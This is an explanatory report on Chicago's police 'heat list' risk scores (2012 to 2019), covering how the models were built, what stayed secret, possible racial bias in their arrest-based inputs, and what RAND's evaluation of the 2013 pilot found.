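# Chicago's Strategic Subject List: how the police risk scores worked, what was kept secret, and whether the inputs carried racial bias

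## What the list was and who was scored

The Strategic Subject List (SSL), which the press often called the "heat list", was a set of risk scores that the Chicago Police Department used from 2012 to 2019. A statistical model used police records to give people with at least one arrest a score of up to 500. The score represented a person's risk of becoming a "party to violence", the department's term for a victim or offender in a shooting. In practice, an offender was someone arrested for the shooting. Five versions of the model carried the SSL name. The department launched the sixth and last version in January 2019 as the Crime and Victimization Risk Model (CVRM), which sorted people into five risk tiers.

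Chicago's models forecast which people would be involved in crime, whereas most predictive policing forecasts where crime will happen. The department described its work as one of the first attempts of this kind in the United States (Chicago Police Department, *CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review*, 2016). Few police forces followed. John Hollywood, a RAND Corporation researcher who helped evaluate the Chicago program, discussed only two other American cases, in Los Angeles and in Pasco County, Florida, when he spoke on the subject in 2024 (Hollywood, in *Person-Based Predictive Policing*).

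Critics, including the American Civil Liberties Union of Illinois, objected that neither the public nor the people scored could see how the police calculated or used the scores. They also objected that police records reflect whom officers choose to stop and arrest, so a model built on those records would carry racial bias into the scores.

### Builders, funders and evaluators

A team under Miles Wernick at the Illinois Institute of Technology (IIT) in Chicago built all six versions. Wernick, an engineer, directed the university's Medical Imaging Research Center and worked on machine learning for medical images and on crime data, according to his university profile (Illinois Institute of Technology's *Miles Wernick*). The police department's Information Services Division removed identifying details from its records and sent them to IIT, IIT calculated the scores, and the division then matched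 the results to named people. Officers could look up the scores on an internal dashboard. The fullest official account of this arrangement is the *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) by the Chicago Office of Inspector General, a city watchdog independent of the police. The office found that, as late as August 2019, the department had not received the algorithm from IIT and could not have run the program without the university.

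Two branches of the US Department of Justice funded the models, with grants that totaled $3.8 million by the Chicago Office of Inspector General's count. The National Institute of Justice, the department's research arm, gave a first grant of $200,000, which Government Technology reported in 2010. At that stage the police, IIT and RAND were working on a system to predict crime hot spots, and forecasts about individuals came later. In 2011 the institute awarded a further $2,999,984 under the title *Chicago Police Predictive Policing Demonstration and Evaluation Project* (National Institute of Justice, 2011). The Bureau of Justice Assistance, which funds local law enforcement, supported later refinements. So the police department's web page on the CVRM credits the National Institute of Justice (Chicago Police Department), while the city's description of the scores it released as open data credits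 the Bureau of Justice Assistance (City of Chicago's *Strategic Subject List*).

RAND, a nonprofit research organization, was both an early partner and the list's evaluator. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) examined whether the first version affected the people on it and the city's homicide rate, but did not assess the model's accuracy. The Chicago Police Department also contracted RAND to evaluate Versions 5 and 6, but the Chicago Office of Inspector General found that nobody at RAND or in the department had evaluated Versions 2 through 5. RAND's work on Version 6 ended early because, according to Hollywood, the department stopped using that version and asked RAND to study its real-time crime centers instead. The department had no outside evaluation to support its 2016 announcement that Version 5 was more than three times as accurate as Version 1.

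The inspector general's staff reviewed Versions 5 and 6. They examined police data, dashboards and arrest reports, and interviewed Wernick, RAND researchers and police personnel. They published their advisory after the program had ended.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2010 | The police, IIT and RAND start work on predicting crime hot spots | Government Technology |
| August 2012 | SSL Version 1 | Chicago Police Department |
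| March 26, 2013 | Pilot list of 426 people | Saunders and colleagues |
| August 2016 | Version 5 in use; last update of the SSL scores | Chicago Police Department; Chicago Office of Inspector General |
| May 2017 | The city releases a de-identified set of scores | City of Chicago |
| January 9, 2019 | CVRM replaces the SSL | Chicago Office of Inspector General |
| September 30, 2019 | Federal grant period ends | Chicago Office of Inspector General |
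| November 1, 2019 | The department shuts the program down | Chicago Office of Inspector General |
| January 23, 2020 | The inspector general's advisory | Chicago Office of Inspector General |

For almost two and a half years, from August 2016 to January 2019, officers were looking at scores that nobody had recalculated.

### The research behind the first version

Both the department and RAND traced Version 1 to the work of Andrew Papachristos, a sociologist then at Yale. He used arrest records to map social ties. The map links two people if the police arrested them together, and if one of them is later arrested with a third person, all three are connected. Across thousands of arrests, these co-arrest links form networks. Papachristos then marked the victims of violence on the map.

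Shootings in Chicago were concentrated among a small share of residents. In *Social Networks and Risk of Homicide Victimization in an African American Community*, Papachristos and Wildeman (2012) studied five years of records from one high-crime part of the city and found that 41 percent of its gun homicides occurred within a network that held less than 4 percent of its population. *Tragic, but not random*, a follow-up by Papachristos, Wildeman and Elizabeth Roberto, extended the method to the whole city and to people who survived being shot. Seventy percent of nonfatal gunshot victims belonged to co-arrest networks, which link people who were arrested together and held less than 6 percent of Chicago's population. Chicago magazine reported that almost 170,000 people had at least one co-arrest link and that the largest network joined 107,740 of them. Inside the networks, the rate of fatal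 and nonfatal gunshot victimization combined was 740.5 per 100,000 people, compared with 62.1 citywide.

A person's odds of being shot also rose with the number of gunshot victims among their immediate contacts, and the pattern extended to contacts two or three steps away. This finding was attractive to a police department looking for a small group of people to reach before the next shooting.

The results, however, are associations, and they don't establish that the ties themselves raise anyone's risk. People whom the police arrest together often share streets, quarrels and habits, any of which could raise the risk for all of them. The networks also include only the ties that police recorded, so they omit friendships that never led to a joint arrest. And a high rate of shootings in a group is weak evidence about any one member. Chicago magazine's figures come to about 7,500 shootings among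 nearly 170,000 people over the whole study period, so at least 95% of the people in the networks were not shot.

The studies also did not predict who would shoot someone, or test whether a police visit would lower anyone's risk. "All I've done at this point is create the damn map," Papachristos told Chicago magazine. He later distanced himself from the department's use of the list because, he said, his research identified potential victims and did not forecast who would shoot someone else, according to a Chicago Sun-Times report quoted in the Cato Institute's *More Data, More Problems*. The department also moved away from his idea of judging people's risk by their associates. By Version 5, the Chicago Police Department said, IIT had found that a person's own recent record was a much better guide to risk than what had happened to his or her associates.

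### Who received a score

The versions of the model that the Chicago Office of Inspector General reviewed gave a score or a tier to everyone with at least one arrest in the four years before IIT ran the calculation, and to nobody else. For the last SSL calculation, the four years ran from August 1, 2012 to July 31, 2016. Chicago's models could not have scored the person Papachristos used to illustrate his finding in the Sun-Times report, someone who has never been shot or arrested but whose friends have been shot.

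The arrest could be for a nonviolent offense. The inspector general gave the example of a misdemeanor such as certain cases of speeding. A gunshot victim with no arrest record got no score. Chicago police give each person they arrest and fingerprint an Individual Record number, which stays with that person through any later arrests, and the models used it to gather the person's history. Victims who had never been arrested had no such number, so the department had no reliable way to connect them to other entries in its files.

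This was a serious gap in a system meant to find future victims. Saunders and colleagues counted 405 homicides in Chicago from March 2013 to March 2014, and 21 percent of the victims had no criminal history. A model limited to people with arrest records would have missed that 21 percent.

Even so, 399,412 people had an SSL score in July 2018, and 313,513 had a CVRM tier in March 2019, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General. The first figure equals about one person for every seven of the city's 2.7 million residents, although Chicago police also arrest people who live elsewhere. The racial makeup of the scored population followed that of the city's arrests. The files that the city and the department published leave out a small share of the people scored.

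The four-year rule held only on the day of the calculation. Someone first arrested in 2017 had no score until the CVRM arrived in 2019, while someone last arrested in 2012 still had a score in 2018.

### The scored population and "the list"

Police officials usually meant a much smaller group when they spoke of the list. The pilot list of March 2013 had 426 names, while the department's file of people with arrest histories had 873,281. The plan was to give each police district the 20 highest-scoring people in its area, along with everyone at the maximum score. The department's Deployment Operations Center then revised the selection using its own intelligence about individuals. Because some districts had few high scorers, people there made the list with lower scores than some people left off elsewhere, as Saunders and colleagues found when they compared the two groups.

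By May 2016 the number had grown to about 1,400 people, who Superintendent Eddie Johnson said were responsible for much of the city's violence. He was quoted in a New York Times story that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser also ran, as *Armed with data, Chicago police try to predict who may shoot*. The same month, Miller (2016), in *More on CPD's "strategic subject list"*, quoted a report that put the figure at about 1,300. Upturn's *In 3 Years, Chicago Police Have Tripled Their Use of a Secret* pointed out that the length of the list meant the number of top scorers the police had decided to act on. The 1,400 figure is equal to roughly one in 285 of the 399,412 people scored.

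The department did not always make clear whether "the list" meant the 1,400 or everyone with a score. Police told the Times that more than 70 percent of the people shot so far in 2016 were on the list. That would be remarkable if they meant the 1,400, but it seems much more likely that they meant everyone with a score. In that case, the figure is close to what an ordinary records check would find, since 79 percent of the homicide victims in RAND's study year had a criminal history of some kind.

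The department later said that its only purpose in scoring the whole population was to find the small group at highest risk (Chicago Police Department). But the dashboard also showed everyone else's scores, so officers could look up the score of a person far below any cutoff for a police visit.

### Arrest, charge and conviction

The terms "arrest", "charge" and "conviction" recur throughout the debate over the list. An arrest happens when police take a person into custody on suspicion of an offense. A charge is a formal accusation that the person committed a particular crime, and it opens a court case. A conviction is a court's finding of guilt, after a trial or a guilty plea. Many arrests don't lead to a conviction, because police may release the person without charges, a prosecutor or judge may drop the case, or a court may acquit.

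Accounts of the SSL have often confused these stages. The Times story, relying on the police, said that the algorithm drew on "arrests and convictions" (Honolulu Star-Advertiser). The inputs that the city and the inspector general published for the last two versions include arrests and victimizations but no convictions. The Chicago Office of Inspector General objected that the models in effect treated every arrested person as having committed the offense. It accepted that waiting for slow courts to reach verdicts would have delayed the scores, but recommended that any future model treat arrests that led to convictions differently from those that did not.

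Besides supplying inputs to the model, arrests determined who was scored, and a later arrest for a shooting counted as the event the model was built to predict. If police arrested a man for carrying a gun and prosecutors dropped the case, he would still have a score, and the gun arrest would count toward it. If police then arrested him for a shooting and a jury acquitted him, he would still be a party to violence under the department's definition, and the forecast would count as correct.

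## How the scores were calculated

Version 1 estimated only how many times more likely a person was to be killed than a member of the general public. Later versions also forecast other events, eventually including surviving a shooting and being arrested for a shooting.

| Version | Predicted outcome | Period | Known inputs | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Being killed | Two years | Two counts of co-arrest links to homicide victims | Multiple of the public's risk, up to "500+" | Saunders and colleagues |
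| 2 to 4 | Involvement in a homicide or nonfatal shooting | Unclear | Nine in a 2014 presentation, including co-arrests | Score of up to 500 | Upturn |
| 5 | Being the victim or offender in a shooting | 18 months | Eight, without co-arrests | Score from 0 to 500 | Chicago Office of Inspector General; City of Chicago |
| 6 (CVRM) | Being a victim or arrestee in a shooting or homicide | 18 months | Six | Five risk tiers | Chicago Police Department |

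The change in the predicted outcome makes the versions hard to compare. Chicago had 405 homicides in the year after the pilot list appeared, but 2,988 shootings in 2015, according to a Chicago Tribune count repeated in Route Fifty's *Identifying future shootings in the Windy City* (2016). When the predicted event is several times as common, more of the people at the top of a list will experience it, even if the model is no better at ranking them. Adding arrests also made the outcome depend partly on police decisions, whereas a homicide is recorded whether or not the police have a suspect.

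Versions 5 and 6 gave each person a single score for both risks, so a high score could mean that someone was likely to be shot, likely to be arrested for a shooting, or both. *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?* (Posadas, 2017), an analysis for Upturn, reported that federal money was supposed to pay for "greater differentiation between offender and victim". The CVRM still put each person in one tier. Wernick later explained why the two risks are hard to separate, when he was working on a similar tool for the police in Elgin, Illinois. He told Moffitt, in an interview in *Stopping Crime with Digital Advantage*, that the people most heavily involved in crime usually end up as both offenders and victims.

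### Version 1 and its cap

Version 1 used only two facts about a person, and did not consider the person's age, arrests or injuries. The first was the number of people arrested with the subject who later became homicide victims, called first-degree links. The second was the number of victims connected to the subject through one other person, called second-degree links. The developers at IIT counted links over the previous five years and gave recent ones more weight. They then fitted a quadratic curve to the data, so each extra link raised the estimated risk by more than the one before.

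Of the 873,281 people with arrest records in the department's file, only 17,754, or about 2 percent, had any such links. Everyone else had a zero on both inputs, so the model could not distinguish between them. Saunders and colleagues found that only 16 percent of the people killed in the following year had a link to an earlier homicide victim, while Hollywood later put the figure at 21 percent. By either figure, about four in five victims were among the people the model could not distinguish.

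At the other end of the scale, the estimates became too large to believe. In early tests, some people with many links appeared to face thousands of times the public's risk of being killed over two years. A small example shows how a quadratic curve can do this. The coefficients are invented, because IIT did not publish its own, and the example combines both kinds of link into one recency-weighted count, L:

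risk multiplier = 1 + 10L + 20L²

With this curve, the first link adds 30 to the multiplier and the tenth adds 390. Chicago's homicide rate at the time was about 15 per 100,000 residents a year, so an average resident had roughly a 0.03 percent chance of being killed within two years. Multiplying that figure by a person's multiplier gives the curve's estimate of that person's chance of being killed in the same period.

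| Weighted links (L) | Multiplier (invented) | Score shown | Implied chance of being killed within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.03% |
| 1 | 31 | 31 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 101 | 101 | 3% |
| 5 | 551 | 500+ | 17% |
| 10 | 2,101 | 500+ | 63% |
| 15 | 4,651 | 500+ | 140% |

A 140 percent chance of being killed is impossible. The curve goes wrong because its shape comes mostly from the large number of people with one or two links, and it keeps climbing at the far end, where there are very few people. Saunders and colleagues also thought that the actual estimates in the thousands were more likely an artifact of the quadratic curve than an accurate measure of anyone's risk.

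The developers responded by setting the maximum at "500+". The cap hid how far the highest estimates exceeded any plausible risk, but it did not correct the curve that produced them. In the example, people with five, ten and fifteen links all get the same score, so an officer could not tell which of them the model ranked highest. Even a true multiplier of 500 would mean about a 15 percent chance of being killed within two years, whereas Saunders and colleagues suggested that someone at "very high risk" of homicide might face a chance of about 1 percent a year.

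A Chicago Tribune article quoted by Upturn presented the cap on the scores as if it were a finding. It described people who in the worst cases were more than 500 times likelier than average to be involved in violence, although the prediction was about being killed.

RAND's figures allow a rough check on the scores. The 426 people on the pilot list had an average score of 269, compared with 30 for the 17,754 people with links who made up RAND's comparison pool. According to Hollywood, three people on the list were among the 405 homicide victims of the following year. That is 0.7 percent of the list, or about 47 times the citywide rate. Because three deaths is such a small number, the true figure could be anywhere from about 10 to 140 times the citywide rate, but even the top of that range is well below the average score of 269. People on the list were in much more danger than the average resident,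 but the scores appear to have exaggerated how much more.

### From two inputs to nine, and then to six

The evidence on Versions 2 to 4 is patchy. Upturn published a list of nine inputs shown in 2014 at a police chiefs' event that was closed to the press. Upturn attributed them to an "initial version" of the Strategic Subject List, but Version 1 had only two inputs, so the nine probably belong to Version 2 or 3. One of them was the number of times the police had arrested a person together with someone previously involved in violence. The department's training material for Version 3 also listed these co-arrests as an input, and the Chicago Office of Inspector General found that the material had not been updated when the input was dropped.

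Press reports from 2016 gave other totals. The New York Times article quoted by Upturn mentioned 10 variables, while The Christian Science Monitor's *Can police big data stop Chicago's spike in crime?* reported 11 weighted ones. The totals may come from different versions or from different ways of counting the same inputs. Outsiders could not be sure which version was in use. In August 2016, Route Fifty was still describing the fourth, although the department said that month that it had reached the fifth.

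The last two versions are much better documented. The city and the inspector general published the same eight inputs for Version 5, and the department listed six for the CVRM. The table lists those six in the department's order of importance.

| Input | 2014 presentation | Version 5 | Version 6 (CVRM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times the person was a shooting victim | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Age at latest arrest | Yes | Yes | Yes |
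| Times the person was a victim of aggravated battery or assault | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trend in crime involvement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arrests for unlawful use of a weapon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arrests for violent offenses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Narcotics arrests | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gang affiliation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Co-arrests with earlier parties to violence | Yes | No | No |

Younger people got higher scores. In the CVRM, two of the three most important inputs recorded harm that others had done to the person being scored, and the two arrest counts were the least important. This supports Hollywood's description of the model as largely a system for predicting victims, although the department's order does not show how much the inputs differed in importance.

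The meaning of the score had changed too. In Version 1, a score of 100 was supposed to mean 100 times the public's risk of being killed. In Version 5, according to the City of Chicago, scores reflected the probability of involvement in a shooting, on a scale from 0 (extremely low risk) to 500 (extremely high risk). The city gave no rule for converting a score into a probability. A person with a score of 400 was supposed to be at higher risk than a person with a score of 200, but not necessarily at twice the risk.

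Chicago police often blamed gangs for the city's shootings, but the department said that gang membership had not been very good at predicting involvement in them and that it wasn't sure why, according to a statement quoted by Posadas. By June 2017 Wernick had dropped both gang affiliation and narcotics arrests from the newest version, as he told The New York Times' *Inside the Algorithm That Tries to Predict Gun Violence in Chicago* (2017). Officers did not get that version until January 2019, so for about a year and a half they kept looking at scores based partly on inputs he had already dropped.

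The Chicago Office of Inspector General found errors in some of the underlying records. Some people had no recorded age at latest arrest, some had criminal activity after their recorded date of death, and some had more weapons incidents in the past four years than in the past ten. These errors affected a small percentage of the people scored, but a missing age could have changed a person's score considerably.

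### Recent incidents and the trend input

The CVRM drew on four years of crime records and gave recent incidents more weight than older ones. The spreadsheet that the Chicago Police Department published with the CVRM tiers listed victimizations and arrests as unweighted counts, so two people with the same counts could get different results.

The department did not publish the weighting formula. Suppose, for illustration, that an incident loses half its weight each year. A weapons arrest today would count as 1, and one from three years ago as 0.125. A man with two weapons arrests from three years ago would have a 2 in the spreadsheet but only 0.25 in the calculation. A man arrested for the first time today would have a 1 in both, so his one arrest would count four times as much as the first man's two. Anyone who tried to rebuild the tiers from the published counts would not know how much weight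 each incident had been given.

The trend input is less clear. The 2014 presentation described it as a "slope", which suggests that the developers fitted a line to a person's incidents over time. On that reading, someone with zero, one, two and three incidents in successive years would have a trend of +1 incident a year, and someone with the same counts in reverse order would have a trend of −1. But in the data that the city released for Version 5, the values ran from −8.2 to 7.3, and Posadas found no explanation of how they were calculated. The values had only a medium correlation with the date of a person's latest contact with the police, so they were not just another measure of how recent the record was.

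It is also unclear which incidents counted toward the trend. The city called the input a trend in "recent criminal activity", while the inspector general called it a trend in "involvement in crime incidents". The inspector general's phrase could cover incidents in which the person was the victim. If it did, a man attacked several times in the past year would have had a rising trend without committing any offense.

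### Co-arrests in the last version

Co-arrests were no longer a listed input in Version 5, but the CVRM used them again in another form. The developers used a conditional random field, a statistical method that estimates values for many connected items together instead of one at a time. Hollywood said this method adjusted the results so that people with many co-arrest links between them had similar scores.

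A simplified example with invented numbers shows the principle. Two men have risks of 30 percent and 10 percent when the model considers only their own records. Their final estimates, x and y, should stay close to those figures, but a co-arrest link also penalizes any gap between them. The model therefore looks for the values that make this sum as small as possible:

(x − 30)² + (y − 10)² + w(x − y)²

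Here w is the strength of the link between the two men. When w is 0, they keep their own estimates of 30 and 10 percent. When w is 0.5, the estimates move to 25 and 15 percent, and when w is 2, they move to 22 and 18 percent. In the CVRM, an estimate of 30 percent fell in Tier 1 and an estimate of 10 percent fell in Tier 3. With w at 2, both men would land in Tier 2, so one would move down a tier and the other would move up because the police had arrested them together.

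The Chicago Police Department said that its outreach program considered people at risk only because of their own "specific recent involvement in crime". That is hard to accept as a description of the tiers, given the smoothing step. The department's spreadsheet included the number of times that a person's first- and second-degree co-arrestees had been parties to violence, but it kept these counts separate from the six inputs. Its breakdown of each person's risk divided the total among those six inputs and assigned none of it to the influence of associates.

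According to redshiftzero's web page *predictive policing*, a person's co-arrestees did influence his or her score. The page raised the concern that people involved in petty crime could move up the list because of who was arrested with them. How often this happened depends on the strength of the links, which the department did not disclose. There is a reasonable case for counting co-arrestees, because Papachristos had found that shootings clustered in co-arrest networks, and the records of a person's associates might reveal a danger that the person's own record misses. But when the department introduced Version 5, it said that a person's own record was a much better guide.

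### The exclusion of race, gender and address

Official accounts agree that race was not an input. The City of Chicago said that Version 5 used neither race nor sex, and the Chicago Police Department said that the CVRM never considered race, gender, ethnicity or place of residence. Wernick told The New York Times that the model avoided race, gender and geography. The city's released data file contained columns for race and sex, but according to the file's description, the algorithm did not use them.

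In remarks to The Verge that Upturn quotes, Wernick described the approach as "unbiased" and compared it to how medical researchers identified smoking as a risk factor for lung cancer. A model that leaves out race can still be biased, because other inputs may be correlated with race and act as proxies for it.

For the Elgin project, Wernick's team again left out race, along with ZIP codes. Lori Andrews, a law professor on the team, told Moffitt that they were also avoiding variables that might infringe on freedom of speech, privacy or association, and that other police departments had gotten into trouble over these. She did not name Chicago, but Wernick's team had used gang affiliation and co-arrest links there, and both are records of association.

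### What remained unpublished

The public eventually learned which facts went into Versions 5 and 6, but not how they were turned into a score. The department refused to release the formula for the SSL. Outsiders could estimate the weight of each input from the released data, but neither the department nor IIT published the weights, the code, the rule for discounting old incidents, the calculation behind the trend input or the strength of the co-arrest adjustment. For each person in the CVRM spreadsheet, the Chicago Police Department gave the percentage that each input contributed to the risk assessment. These percentages help explain an individual result, but they are not enough to calculate a new one.

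Some documentation became public only through records requests, including an IIT memo about the CVRM that Jiao obtained and reproduced in *Patrolling the Future* (2020), an undergraduate thesis at Duke University. Jiao's summary of the risk factors includes drug arrests and gang affiliation, neither of which is among the six inputs that the department listed for the CVRM. Either the memo described an earlier version of the model or the summary mixed versions.

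The CVRM also took many months to run, according to redshiftzero's summary of RAND's findings. Hollywood, drawing in part on a RAND evaluation of the city's real-time crime centers by Agniel, Woods and colleagues (2019), called the models "operationally unsuitable". A judgment about who is in danger of being shot needs to be current, and giving recent incidents extra weight does little good if the calculation is many months old.

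### How accurate the developers said the models were

In 2015 the developers reported that 29 percent of the 400 people with the highest scores had been involved in gun violence over 18 months, which means 116 had been involved and 284 had not. Two years later Wernick told The New York Times that about one-third of the top 400 would be involved in a shooting in the next 18 months. The Chicago Police Department published a range of probabilities for each CVRM tier, which translate into numbers of people as follows.

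| Tier | Risk level | Of 100 people, involved within 18 months | Not involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very high | 27 to 35 | 65 to 73 |
| 2 | High | 15 to 27 | 73 to 85 |
| 3 | Moderate | 5 to 15 | 85 to 95 |
| 4 | Low | 1 to 5 | 95 to 99 |
| 5 | Very low | 0 to 1 | 99 to 100 |

If these figures are right, the model separated people by risk very effectively, since someone in Tier 1 was at least 27 times as likely as someone in Tier 5 to be involved in a shooting or homicide. Yet about two-thirds of the people in Tier 1 would not be involved in either during the next 18 months. Among the 27 to 35 who were, the table does not distinguish between those who were shot and those whom the police arrested. An officer who assumed that everyone in Tier 1 was a future shooter would be wrong about most of them, including some who were later involved in a shooting as victims.

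The tier table is a claim about calibration, or how well predicted risk matches actual risk. To test this properly, researchers fit a model to one period and compare its forecasts with what happens in a later one, because a model can closely match the records it was built on and still do worse on new cases. The department said that its probabilities came from "historical data" but did not say whether those data were separate from the data IIT had used to build the model. Hollywood labeled the CVRM's accuracy figures "self-reported" and said that the department had never validated the models. He still considered their forecasts statistically valid, but too weak and general to tell the police what to do about a particular person.

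The New York Times partly checked Wernick's figure of one-third against the released data for Version 5 and concluded that the data appeared to support it. More than a third of the people with a score of 500 had been involved in a shooting or murder in 2016. But the scores drew on records up to July 31, 2016, so a man shot that April would already have had a higher score because of it. The newspaper estimated that being shot might raise a score of 460 by about 20 points and considered the effect small, but a shooting that raised a score cannot be evidence that the score predicted it.

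Police officials also said that more than 80 percent of people arrested in connection with recent shootings were on the SSL, according to Route Fifty. Like their figure for shooting victims, this is weak evidence of the model's accuracy if officials counted everyone with a score.

Whether a forecast that is right about one person in three is good enough depends on what happens to the other two. Saunders and colleagues cite the criminologist Richard Berk's argument that wrongly identifying someone as a future offender is likely to do less harm than missing a real one. This is plausible if the person flagged gets a visit from a social worker and an offer of job training, but much less plausible if they get closer police attention or a harsher charge.

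## What police did with the scores, and with what effect

On March 26, 2013, the Chicago Police Department put 426 people on its first list and sent their names to the commanders of its 22 districts. The department called these people "persons of interest" but gave commanders little guidance on what to do about them. It expected commanders to use the programs in the city's gang violence strategy where they could, and to answer for their work at COMPSTAT meetings, where senior police question them about crime in their districts.

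Saunders and colleagues followed this pilot for RAND. Between October 2013 and June 2014 they held 43 interviews with commanders or their executive officers, covering every district, and sat in on 17 COMPSTAT meetings. Of the 48 presentations they watched, 33 did not mention the list and 6 mentioned it without discussion. In the other 9, senior officers gave some advice, such as having beat officers take the lead in contacting people, or finding ways to detain listed people for longer instead of arresting them for minor offenses that led to immediate release. The researchers saw nobody follow up on this advice at the meetings.

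Commanders in 7 districts assigned officers to contact people on the list, usually at home. In 10 districts, commanders told officers to make contact if they happened to notice someone on the list, and the other 5 did some of both. Only one district had a formal program for preventing gun violence among listed people. The commander or her designee and someone from a nonprofit that helps former prisoners visited listed people or their families to warn them of the danger. This program reached less than 5 percent of the list. Saunders and colleagues doubted whether the pilot as a whole counted as a prevention strategy.

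### How RAND looked for an effect

The department was unwilling to choose at random who went on the list, so RAND could not run an experiment. But the department had left off some people who scored as high as those on the list, so the researchers could build a comparison group from a pool of 17,754 people with a co-arrest link to a homicide victim.

The researchers first estimated each person's probability, p, of being on the list from their age, police record, co-arrest links and risk score. They then gave each person in the pool a weight of p/(1 − p). Someone with an estimated 50 percent chance of being on the list had a weight of 1, while someone with a 10 percent chance had a weight of 0.11. The weighting brought the pool's averages much closer to those of the list.

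| Average | On the list | Pool before weighting | Pool after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at last arrest | 22.6 | 26.2 | 22.9 |
| Earlier arrests | 18.9 | 11.3 | 18.1 |
| Contact cards | 40.8 | 12.2 | 34.5 |
| First-degree links to homicide victims | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Second-degree links to homicide victims | 7.3 | 1.5 | 6.3 |
| Risk score | 269 | 30 | 209 |
| Share African American | 77% | 77.5% | 76.9% |

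A contact card is a record that an officer fills in after stopping someone or talking to them. The average person on the list was in his early twenties and had about 19 arrests, so the police already knew these people well.

Most of the 17,754 people got very small weights, so the comparison group provided only as much statistical information as 273 equally weighted people. Listed people still had higher scores and more second-degree links, and the researchers adjusted for both differences in a regression.

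Weighting could balance the groups only on information in RAND's data, which did not include the intelligence that the department's analysts had also used in choosing names. If the analysts picked a man because they had heard that he was carrying a gun, his closest match in the comparison group might be someone with the same record and no gun.

### Homicides, shootings and police contact

Chicago averaged about 38 homicides a month over the ten years that RAND examined. In a time-series model, the introduction of the list coincided with a drop of 3.9 homicides a month. Saunders and colleagues repeated the calculation with false starting dates. Every month from October 2012 to March 2013, before commanders could have acted on the list, produced an even larger drop, up to 6.3 a month for February. Homicides had already begun to fall, and the list did not appear to speed up the decline.

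However, this test was unlikely to detect a benefit. Only 3 of the city's 405 homicide victims in the following year were on the list. If the police had saved all three, the city's total would have fallen by less than 1 percent. For the effect to be visible, people on the list would also have had to commit many fewer killings.

The three deaths amount to 0.7 percent of the people on the list. In the comparison pool, 64 of 17,754 people were homicide victims, or 0.36 percent, so people on the list were killed at about twice the rate of others with co-arrest links to victims. The paper's discussion section gives the pool's rate as 0.036 percent, a misprint that would make the difference almost twentyfold.

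After weighting and adjustment, the researchers compared the two groups on several outcomes over one year. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. The approximate ranges are calculated from the standard errors in the paper.

| Outcome | Odds ratio, listed versus comparison | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | 0.37 to 1.75 |
| Victim of a murder | 1.04 | 0.28 to 3.85 |
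| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 | 1.24 to 6.70 |
| Arrest for murder | 1.57 | 0.64 to 3.89 |

The study therefore detected no effect on the risk of being killed or shot, but its estimates are too imprecise to rule one out. The results are consistent with the list having cut the odds of being shot by more than half or raised them by three-quarters.

In the year after the list came out, 77 percent of the people on it had at least one new contact card, and almost 90 percent had some recorded interaction with the department. Saunders and colleagues estimated that listed people were 50 percent more likely than the comparison group to have a contact card and 39 percent more likely to have any interaction. They cautioned that officers may simply have been more careful to fill in cards for people on the list. Police arrested 60 percent of listed people during the year, but the difference from the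 comparison group was not statistically significant, and most of those arrested left jail within hours or days.

### Why were there more arrests for shootings?

The study's best-known result, an odds ratio of 2.88, is based on nine arrests among the 426 people on the list. Saunders and colleagues counted five arrests in the matched comparison group but did not say what group size that number refers to. If it refers to the effective sample of 273, both groups had an arrest rate of about 2 percent. If they scaled it to 426 people, the listed group's rate was 1.8 times as high. The rest of the difference comes from the regression adjustment. This is a little surprising, because listed people had higher risk scores and adjusting for that might have been expected to shrink the gap.

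The result could also be due to chance. The researchers tested five outcomes, and if the list affected none of them and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one result this strong would be about 7 percent.

If the increase was real, the list may have backfired, leading people on it to commit more shootings. The dates of the shootings could have helped to settle this, because the list cannot have caused a shooting that happened before it existed. But the police data included dates for only five of the nine, four of which happened after the list came out. In the unweighted pool, a similar share of the dated shootings, 60 of 68, came afterward. Saunders and colleagues thought a backfire unlikely but did not rule it out. One reason they doubted it was that commanders spoke freely about the pilot's other problems and never mentioned a surge in shootings by listed people.

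Another possibility is that officers watched listed people more closely and so caught more of them. The researchers tested this with a mediation analysis, which separates the part of an association that runs through an intermediate step, here police contact, from the rest. Being on the list was associated with more contact (0.41), but contact had almost no association with arrest for a shooting (0.024). Multiplying these estimates gives an indirect effect of about 0.01, compared with a direct effect of 1.06. The paper reports a total of 1.18, somewhat more than the sum of the two effects, but even on that total about nine-tenths of the association does not run through contact. This counts against the idea that street stops led to the arrests, but it is weaker evidence about the role of detectives or informants, whose attention to a person may never produce a contact card.

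The police offered a third explanation, telling the researchers that officers looked through the list for possible suspects after a shooting. Fortune (2016) reported a similar account from Hollywood, one of the study's authors, who said the program "just got lost" among other anti-crime efforts until the police needed to find suspects. Both accounts fit the mediation result, since a detective can take a name from a list without first stopping the person on the street.

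It is also possible that the list changed nothing and the analysts had picked people who were already likely to be arrested. Nine arrests are too few to tell whether that happened or officers used the list to find suspects. The police account makes the second explanation more plausible, but RAND did not have case files showing how officers identified the nine people.

Saunders and colleagues wrote that the pilot "may have improved justice by identifying more perpetrators". That depends on whether the police arrested the right people. The study measured arrests, not verdicts, and a model built to find likely homicide victims is a questionable way to identify shooters. Using the scores to choose suspects would also have distorted later tests of accuracy. Once the models began to count an arrest for a shooting as a correct forecast, officers could help make the forecasts come true by arresting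 people with high scores.

### What the pilot can say about later versions

The Chicago Police Department responded in August 2016 that RAND's findings were "no longer relevant". It accepted that the first months of the program had shown no demonstrable benefit, but said its model and its visits to people at risk had improved greatly. Every district was now making the visits, and senior officers reviewed figures on them at weekly COMPSTAT meetings.

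The objection is partly right. The pilot used a model with only two inputs, and most districts had no program to go with it, so the results cannot show whether a better model or a proper program would have reduced shootings. Saunders and colleagues raised much the same question, asking whether the idea had failed or only its implementation. The department argued that its later visits worked better, but it based this on changes in procedure. It had no comparable study of those visits, and nobody had measured whether the people visited were any safer.

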